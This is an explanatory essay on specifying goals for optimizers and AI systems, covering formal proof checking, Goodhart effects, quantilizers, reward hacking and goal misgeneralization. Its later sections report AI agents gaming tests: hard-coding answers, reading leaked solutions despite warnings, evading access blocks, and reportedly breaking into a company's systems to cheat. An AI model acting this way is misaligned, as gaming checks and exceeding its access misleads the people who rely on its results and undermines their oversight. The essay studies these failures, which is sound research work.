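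Overconfidence does not always rule out total trust. *Local Trust* gives an example in which Alice is overconfident when she is 75% sure, but letting her decide is still better, whatever the payoffs. The choice to delegate comes before anyone hears her estimate, so errors at one level of confidence can be outweighed by better judgment at others.

Trust can also be limited to certain questions. Dorst and colleagues mention that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Total trust describes what people must believe about the expert's estimates, but it does not determine which questions they should defer on, and they still need evidence for that belief.

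### Whose goal the system serves

In the well example, the program supplies the probabilities and the landowner's gains and losses determine the choice. Suppose the program makes the same accurate estimates but chooses whatever leads to the most wells. It will drill every time, and the landowner will lose $10,000 on average. Trust in a system's estimates justifies delegating a decision to it only if the system applies those estimates to the right goal.

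The work on proofs makes the same assumption in a different way. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the program contains a definition of expected utility, which the verifier uses to compare actions. The suggester can have any purpose, because the verifier blocks any action it cannot justify by that definition. The program also needs an accurate description of the world, as does any proof about effects on the world.

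An agent can find its successor's goal by examining the code only if the code states that goal. Neither approach explains how to identify the goal of a system that learned its behavior through training, and such a system may not have the goal its designer intended.

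## Stating a criterion without knowing what will satisfy it

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but as Arbital points out, they understood the criterion it used to choose them. Anyone who delegates a search hopes to be in the same position, able to specify what counts as a good result without knowing which result the search will find. That hope rests on three premises.

People can define a criterion without listing the answers that satisfy it best. For example, anyone can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 600-digit number. One multiplication tests a proposed pair, even if nobody knows how to find one. The LessWrong post *Asking Precise Questions* imagines a box that is as smart as a million Einsteins working together for a century but solves only precisely specified problems. The user can write any program that scores candidates, and the box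 looks for the candidate with the highest score. The user can't tell it to analyze an experiment, but can ask for the settings of ten parameters that best explain the data.

The second premise is that writing a criterion takes a different skill from finding something that meets it. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859 but could not prove it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude found a 17-million-line proof in November 2026.

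A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* recalled a Robert Sheckley story that casts doubt on the idea that one can state a criterion without knowing what will satisfy it. In the story, a machine can answer any question, but visitors learn almost nothing from it because phrasing a question properly requires already knowing most of the answer. Something like this happens in mathematics. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that the main library of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, defined neither quantity. Somebody had to write those definitions before anyone could ask a machine for a proof in Lean. Writing them takes real work, but much less than proving the conjecture.

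### Can any criterion drive a search?

The third premise is that somebody could in principle build an optimizer for any criterion. Nick Bostrom (2012) called a version of this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Under this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

The tour program shows why this is plausible. The method of Bellman, Held and Karp finds the longest round trip through 15 cities as easily as the shortest if the programmer replaces "shortest" with "longest" at each step. Arbital's entry on the thesis makes the same point about a more capable searcher. People offered a fortune for every paperclip they made would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. A machine could do the same reasoning and act on it without the payment.

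Some philosophers object that reason rules out certain goals. If there are moral truths that would move any rational being who understood them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and give up a monstrous goal. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought such a man was irrational, even if he pursued his preferences effectively.

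Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have that skill and still be irrational in Parfit's sense. If a programmer stored every moral truth in the tour program's memory, the program would return the same tour as before, because the line of code that compares tours would not use them. This answers the objection about what is possible, but it does not show which goals a machine is likely to have if people build it another way, such as by training it.

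"Any criterion" is slightly too strong. Suppose someone asks for the shortest program that performs some task. A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* pointed out that some shorter programs may run forever without anyone being able to prove it, so the search can never rule them out. A time limit solves this, because the machine can run each shorter program for the permitted time and discard the ones that fail.

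### Four abilities in one phrase

Even if all three premises hold, "the designer can specify the goal" may mean any of four things:

1. The designer can write a criterion down exactly.
2. The designer can write the right one, so that the answers it ranks highest are answers they want.
3. The designer can get the machine to search by it.
4. The designer can recognize whether an answer meets it.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. Most people can tell a funny joke from a dull one but could not write a rule for doing so. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory has an exact criterion, a machine that follows it and a reliable count of the bottles, but goes bankrupt because maximum production was the wrong goal. The designer of the tour program has the first three abilities but can't tell from a tour alone that it is the shortest.

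The argument from chess establishes only the first ability, that a programmer can define a win without knowing the moves that lead to one. The other three depend on the choice of example. A win is the right criterion for a programmer who wants to win, but not for a parent who wants a program that keeps an eight-year-old interested. Deep Blue searched for wins because its programmers wrote the code that compared moves, though they had to use a rough score wherever the search stopped before the end of the game. Once the game is over, anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

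An example in *Asking Precise Questions* shows how easily someone can have one of the first two abilities without the other. The box's user can't ask for a program that plays Go well, but can ask for one that beats a particular Go program, even with a nine-stone handicap. A program could satisfy such a request and still play Go badly, as the opponent trained to beat KataGo shows.

One commenter asked why the user could not simply demand perfect play, which has an exact definition. The user could, and that criterion would be much closer to what they want. But nobody can tell whether a program plays perfectly on a full-sized board, so the user would gain the second ability and lose the fourth.

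### Proofs that nobody foresaw

Formal mathematics comes closest to providing all four. A mathematician writes a theorem in Lean and puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. A program called the kernel then checks every step of whatever replaces that word. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in this form, 1,642 of them open problems. A proof counts if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The project also uses tools to catch proofs that cheat by changing what a term in the theorem means.

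The third ability matters less here than elsewhere, because the kernel, like the verifier in Fallenstein and Soares's design, applies the same test no matter what produced the proof. The mathematician therefore doesn't need to know what the model was really searching for.

A clear example is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very strongly, but the conjecture implies that they do so only briefly. Its exact form is an inequality that bounds a wave's size, averaged over an interval of time, by a measure of how large and rough the wave was at the start. Mathematicians could therefore state precisely what they wanted to prove 35 years before anyone could prove it in general. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

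OpenAI announced a proof for every dimension on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18 and completed a Lean version the next day. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. No such equation appears in Sogge's inequality, and nobody had to think of one to ask for a proof.

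Mathematicians want more from a proof than validity. OpenAI described the manuscripts it released as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with Lean's main library and found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in the human-built library. This is unsurprising, because brevity and clarity don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* had raised the issue with an earlier computer proof, of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which people took about two years to turn into something they could understand.

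The kernel also doesn't check whether an ordinary written proof is correct, even when a model claims to have translated it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a GPT-6 model a flawed proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who took this as a check of the original argument would have accepted an incorrect proof.

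They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The written paper bounds a certain function using four more derivatives than it bounds, while the closest Lean version uses five more. This does not put the theorem in doubt. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

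Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with the halting problem, particular cases can still be solved. A careful person can translate a given theorem correctly, though even careful people make mistakes.

### Theorems that nobody meant

*Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement a misformalization if it does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. Sometimes the translator makes a mistake, sometimes the source leaves out a condition that its readers would take for granted, and sometimes the source itself is wrong. The project has fixed 291 misformalizations.

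A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. Paul Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set modulo some number v, which means that every nonzero remainder on division by v occurs exactly once as a difference. Alexeev and Mixon (2025) showed that this is false in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*. They also noticed that the existing Lean statement of the conjecture allowed v to be 0, a small slip that made the formal statement true.

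Different whole numbers are never equal modulo 0, so the statement becomes one about ordinary differences, which is true if infinite sets are allowed. For each missing difference d, one can add two numbers that are d apart and far enough from the others that no difference repeats, and continue forever. A prover given the faulty statement could have "confirmed" a false conjecture. Alexeev and Mixon let ChatGPT write the whole Lean proof of their own result, but they checked the statement themselves and proved several extra facts to test whether their definitions behaved as expected.

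In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The formal statement contained an unintended condition, but the proof did not use it. The larger problem was that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, explained this in a discussion that began with Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. He added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, which is in the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as writing that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question but called this speculation.

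Something similar happened with problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on January 4, 2026, but it was unclear whether the proof settled the version Erdős had intended. Participants on Bloom's website worked out which version that was. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it, and mathematicians now regard the problem as solved. Asking the wrong question did little harm here because people noticed and could ask again.

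To estimate how common such errors are, *Formal Conjectures* audited 100 of its statements, mostly results that mathematicians had already proved. At least 14 were unfaithful to the intended problem. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could make a prover look more successful than it was.

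Provers find such errors more often than this rate suggests. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the collection, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find misformalizations. This happens because an error can make an open statement easy to settle. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are easy for this reason, and a prover solves all of those but only 1% of the others. It will solve about 40 in total, and three quarters of them will be misformalized. If a better prover solves half of the others, the same 30 will make up only about 6% of its successes.

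People can also reduce the number of misformalized statements. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, reports that humans reviewed all 44 conjectures that another Google DeepMind system had resolved and found no misformalizations, although it says its own collection probably contains some. Another safeguard is to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only notation and similar details. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes the same division of labor, in which mathematicians choose the questions and make sure the Lean statements reflect what they mean.

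Questions that ask for a value need extra care. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. If a formal version left a blank for the number, a solver could write "the smallest number of colors that works" and prove it correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which accepts only proofs and disproofs, avoids this by stating a separate conjecture for each of 5, 6 and 7, the only answers mathematicians have not ruled out.

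### Measured scores and ordinary words

Most problems don't involve proving a theorem, but solutions to many of them can be measured. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs that score well on such a measure. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system keeps promising versions and changes them again.

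In one case, the score measured exactly what the researchers wanted, which was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Anyone can count the multiplications and check the algebra.

In another case, Google wanted a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in its data centers without stranding capacity, as happens when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free. The engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator on records of past workloads, as a proxy for performance on future ones. Measurements after deployment showed that the winning rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Unlike a theorem about all whole numbers, a simulation covers only what the engineers put into it, and a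 strong search may exploit whatever they left out.

When a task is stated in ordinary words, even how to measure success can be in doubt. Commenters on *Asking Precise Questions* discussed whether the box could translate between languages. One suggested METEOR, a program that scores a translation by how well its words match those of a human translation. Another objected with a sentence from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "This sentence would be very difficult to translate into French." A word-for-word French version makes little sense, because it is already in French. The translators instead wrote a French sentence that describes itself as difficult to translate into English. A score based on matching words would penalize them for changing "French" to "English", although the change preserves the joke.

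Someone who asks a language model for a translation doesn't write a scoring program. The model's training determines how it interprets the word "translate", so the user has delegated part of the criterion along with the search. This often works well, and a bilingual reader can judge the result, but the training may not have given the model the aim the user had in mind.

### Asking the optimizer what people would want

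If people cannot write down what they want, they might ask the optimizer to work that out too. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagined a man named Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A only because he mistakenly believes it holds the diamond, which is in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help would therefore give him box B.

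Yudkowsky wanted a machine to do the same for humanity. It would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, called the general approach indirect normativity: designers specify a process for finding the standard by which the machine should act, and the machine carries it out. He argued that people have held terrible moral views in the past and probably still hold some, and that a machine that reasons better than they do could correct these mistakes if its instructions did not fix them. He also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. That instruction is shorter, but it assumes that there is a fact about what is right and that people could live with the result.

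The main objection is that the process is itself a criterion. Fred has one false belief, and it is clear how to correct it. To extrapolate the wishes of humanity, the designers have to decide whose wishes count, how far to idealize them, and how much agreement is enough. If what people end up wanting depends on the order in which they learn things, the designers also have to choose that order. They have to make these choices before the machine starts, and different choices could lead to different answers.

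Yudkowsky anticipated this and applied the process to itself, so that the machine would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. This might correct some early mistakes, but the process still needs a starting point. Suppose three people have to choose a voting rule, and two prefer majority rule while the third prefers unanimity. If they start with majority rule, they keep it by two votes to one. If they start with unanimity, the third person vetoes any change. The outcome therefore depends on which rule they start with.

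Indirect specification may still be an improvement, since people may find it easier to say how to correct a mistaken wish than to list everything worth wanting. But nobody has yet described such a correction process precisely enough for a machine to run it. Its designers would also have trouble recognizing a correct result, because the process is meant to reach conclusions that people with their present beliefs might reject.

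## What stronger search does to a flawed criterion

Designers who delegate a search can't foresee its answer, so even if they suspect that their criterion has flaws, they may be unable to tell which flaw will matter.

Suppose someone entering the distances for the round trip through 15 cities types 3 kilometers instead of 300 for one pair of distant cities. The cities form 105 pairs and each tour uses 15 of them, so one tour in seven includes the faulty leg. All of those tours look 297 kilometers shorter than they are, so the program will very probably return one of them. If the mistake had made the leg too long, the program would have avoided it, and the driver would have lost little or nothing. The search favors answers that mistakes make look better, so the mistakes don't average out. Testing the distance table on hand-drawn tours would probably not reveal the problem, since people rarely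 draw tours that go directly between distant cities.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the statistical version of this effect. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Anyone who picks that investment and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

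The effect grows with the number of options. Let V be an option's true value and X the error in measuring it, so that its score on the proxy is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they vary equally, on average half of any score is true value:

E(V | U) = U/2.

The table shows what to expect from picking the option with the highest score.

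| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this case, a stronger search makes the score more misleading but still finds better answers. The winner's score overstates its true value by 1.8 with 100 options and by 2.7 with 10,000. However, the winner's true value also rises, and it stays at about 71% of the best available.

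Goodhart's law is usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is too pessimistic for this example, because selecting by the measure still yields better options.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they called "disciplined skepticism". Here that means halving every score, which makes the forecast accurate but leaves the same option in first place. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. An option that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 2, while one that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of only 1, so the first is the better choice. To make this correction, the designer has to know roughly how large the errors are.

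Smith and Winkler's simulations also showed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, and this pattern still held in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When one option is far better than the rest, errors seldom change which one is chosen.

### Rare but enormous errors

The bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. A score of 5.4 could come from a true value of 2.7 and an error of 2.7, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 5.4. The first combination is about 1,500 times as likely.

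Some errors have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than exponentially. For example, a bug in a scoring program might give a worthless option almost any score. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1, and true values still follow the bell curve. The winner among 100 options then typically scores about 12, and its true value averages about 0.3. With 10,000 options, the typical winning score rises to about 120 and the winner's average true value falls to about 0.03. An option picked at random has an average true value of 0, so searching 100 times as many options removes most of the benefit of searching.

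Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then

E(V | V + X ≥ t) → E(V) as t → ∞.

As the required score t rises, the options that reach it become no better on average than options picked at random. Their average true value instead grows without bound if the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit.

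Kwa and colleagues applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from straying far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while barely departing from the original behavior, yet are no more useful than the original model.

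The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for text that one reward model would score too highly raised its score only slightly. But they could not search all possible texts, and light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of true value.

One of their examples shows why independence matters. Suppose the proxy measures very good and very bad options perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every true value, yet nearly all the options with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large errors, whose true value is at most 1.

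In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported that a language model's performance by the true standard starts to fall when training pushes it too far toward high scores from a flawed reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the answers the reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

### Searching less hard

If the highest score may come from an error, the designer can build an agent that doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one such agent, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed. The designer supplies a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the criterion and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

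No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, so for any cost c that is never negative,

E_Q(c) ≤ E_γ(c)/q,

where E_Q is the average for the quantilizer and E_γ the average for the base distribution. If people acting normally would cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will cause one at most once in 10,000 times. Nobody has to know in advance which actions would be disastrous, which makes the guarantee valuable to a designer who can't foresee the flaw in the criterion.

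Picking at random from the top 1% of options, instead of taking the top-scoring one, gives better results on average when the proxy can be badly wrong and worse results otherwise. With 10,000 options and bell-curve errors, the random pick has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the top-scoring option. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, the random pick averages about 0.2, compared with 0.03.

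The guarantee is weakest where search is most useful. Suppose the base distribution for the 15-city trip makes every tour equally likely. To be sure of the shortest one, the designer would have to set q to 1 divided by the number of tours. The bound would then allow an expected cost more than 43 billion times the average for a random tour. A better base distribution helps, but if it consists of what people would do, the quantilizer cannot find an answer that nobody would have tried.

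The bound also weakens over repeated choices. Over six choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely as it was under γ. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

### Leaving something out

A criterion can also omit something the designer cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a machine whose criterion includes only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, so the machine can't increase every attribute forever. They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the criterion includes.

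Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table shows one path the system could take, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

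| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As search gets stronger, the proxy keeps rising, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked only early results would conclude that the criterion was working.

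In this version the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. The second condition often fails in small problems. For example, a tour program that ignores tolls has an incomplete criterion, but the total toll is limited because no tour has more than 15 legs.

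One reply is to keep the machine uncertain about the goal, as Eckersley argued in a 2018 paper that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite. Suppose the recommender assigns a 50% chance that diversity and well-being matter as much as revenue and engagement, and a 50% chance that they don't matter at all. The plan with the highest expected value sets revenue and engagement at 6.3 and diversity and well-being at 3.2. If all four matter, the true value is 19.0 instead of 14.1. If only revenue and engagement matter, it is 12.6 instead of 14.1, about 11% less. That loss is modest, but the method works only if the possibilities given to the machine include the omitted attribute. If nobody thought of well-being, the machine will reduce it to zero as before.

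Another reply is to revise the criterion after seeing results. In the example, designers who looked at all four attributes midway could stop there or change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this works only under certain conditions. If the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing, the designer can guarantee improvement by always including in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most, but the machine must then change the world slowly enough for the designer to react. The model also assumes that the designer can see every attribute, including the ones that were too hard to measure for the proxy.

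### Programs that pass the tests

Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit programs, produce more code than people can read, so developers often use automated tests as a proxy for whether the code is good. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks, which range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run the visible tests, which check each feature separately, but never saw the hidden tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. A program that meets the written specification should pass both, so the gap between the two pass rates shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

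One task was to write a compiler. A search program called AIDE had a coding agent write successive versions and built on the ones that scored best. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version did not compile anything. The agent had worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and stored it in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it. A less thorough search might have stopped at the genuine compiler.

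Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, although the second looks more like incomplete work. The second case misleads the developer just as much, because the visible score is almost perfect in both.

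Longer searches did not close the gap for any of the three coding agents tested, and for two of them, Codex and Claude Code, it grew in the later steps. The gap also tended to be larger on bigger projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in code size, though the relationship was loose.

Zhao and colleagues also tried revising the criterion by adding visible tests that combined features. This cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests seem to help only when the agent can do the work that the original tests didn't require.

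### Forbidding shortcuts that nobody has foreseen

Instead of improving the tests, a designer can tell the agent not to exploit them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested how well this works in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. To each of 89 computing tasks, they added a folder containing the solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Monitoring software recorded whether the agent opened those files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did.

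| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

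The figures without a warning are hard to interpret because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The results with the general warning, which said that there might be an unintended way to solve the task and that the agent should avoid using it, are more informative. The warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the models opened the files, but Gemini opened them more often than it had without the warning.

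Naming the shortcut worked much better than a general warning, but a designer can do that only after thinking of the shortcut. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the general warning as the most realistic case. Even a specific ban can leave a gap. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of shortcut, so no single figure shows how often a model will exploit a flawed criterion. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The models did so on 78% to 100% of tasks. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time.

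Blocking one shortcut can lead an agent to find another, including one that the test's designer would be unlikely to think of prohibiting. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that agents that could not find leaked answers on the web looked for the test's source code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that agents that had lost access to parts of GitHub tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

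It is unclear whether more capable models do this more often. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Rogero cites a report in which the coding company Cursor found the opposite for most model families, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception. Both findings could be right, because a stronger model is better both at doing the task properly and at finding ways around it. Rogero concludes that the shortcuts have at least become more sophisticated.

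When cheating is common, a high score can be a reason for suspicion. To find cheating by OpenAI's o3 model, METR first manually inspected runs with abnormally high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It then read every run on three groups of tasks and found many more attempts, most of which it had missed because they failed.

A year later, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three a reliable measure of what the model can do.

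## Whether training gives a system the goal its designer states

Deep Blue's programmers wrote the code that scored positions, and the machine ran that code each time it chose a move. The developers of a language model also write a training criterion, but the finished model doesn't run it, so it is harder to know whether the model is searching for what they specified.

A language model is a neural network that computes its output using billions of numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and the training software changes the weights slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When training ends, the developers can switch off the grader and the model will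 keep working, whereas Deep Blue could not have chosen a move without its scoring code.

The grader's criterion affects the finished model only through the changes it caused during training. If two tendencies lead to the same outputs on every training task, they earn the same scores, so the scores cannot favor one over the other. They may still produce very different behavior in situations training never included.

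*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the case in which the trained system is itself an optimizer, which it calls a mesa-optimizer. Training searches for weights that score well by the developers' criterion, and the resulting system searches for actions that rank high by its own criterion, called the mesa-objective. The paper compares training to natural selection, which favored ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who pursue other things, such as food, friendship and status.

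"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) called the problem of choosing the right training criterion outer alignment, and the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that criterion inner alignment. A designer who solves the first can still fail at the second. The paper reported no experiments, and it acknowledged that many networks may rely on rules of thumb rather than search. Such a network can still act as if it had the wrong goal, as a video game experiment showed three years later.

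### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), rewarding it only for getting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

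The researchers wanted the network to get the coin and rewarded nothing else, so the criterion was not at fault. But in training, running to the right had earned exactly the same rewards as seeking the coin, so training favored neither. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to instill. Better scoring on the same levels would not have prevented it.

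Another of their games rewarded the network for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In levels with more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Moving the coin in even a few percent of the training levels made the network much less likely to miss it. This remedy works well when the designer knows which two goals to separate. But for a system that does many kinds of work, nobody can list all the goals that would fit its training equally well. Many algorithms can fit the same data, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still treats the question of which one training will select as open for mathematicians.

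Nobody could tell the CoinRun network that the goal was to reach the coin. People can explain to a language model what they want, and the model can often restate it accurately, but whether this solves the problem is disputed.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the designer of an optimizer gives up knowing the answer but still chooses the criterion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that present methods do not give AI developers that choice. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns a designer who writes the search, whereas the book describes modern AI systems as grown, not crafted.

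The book compares training to the evolution of human tastes. Natural selection gave people a liking for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection had rewarded would have had trouble predicting that people would make and enjoy sucralose.

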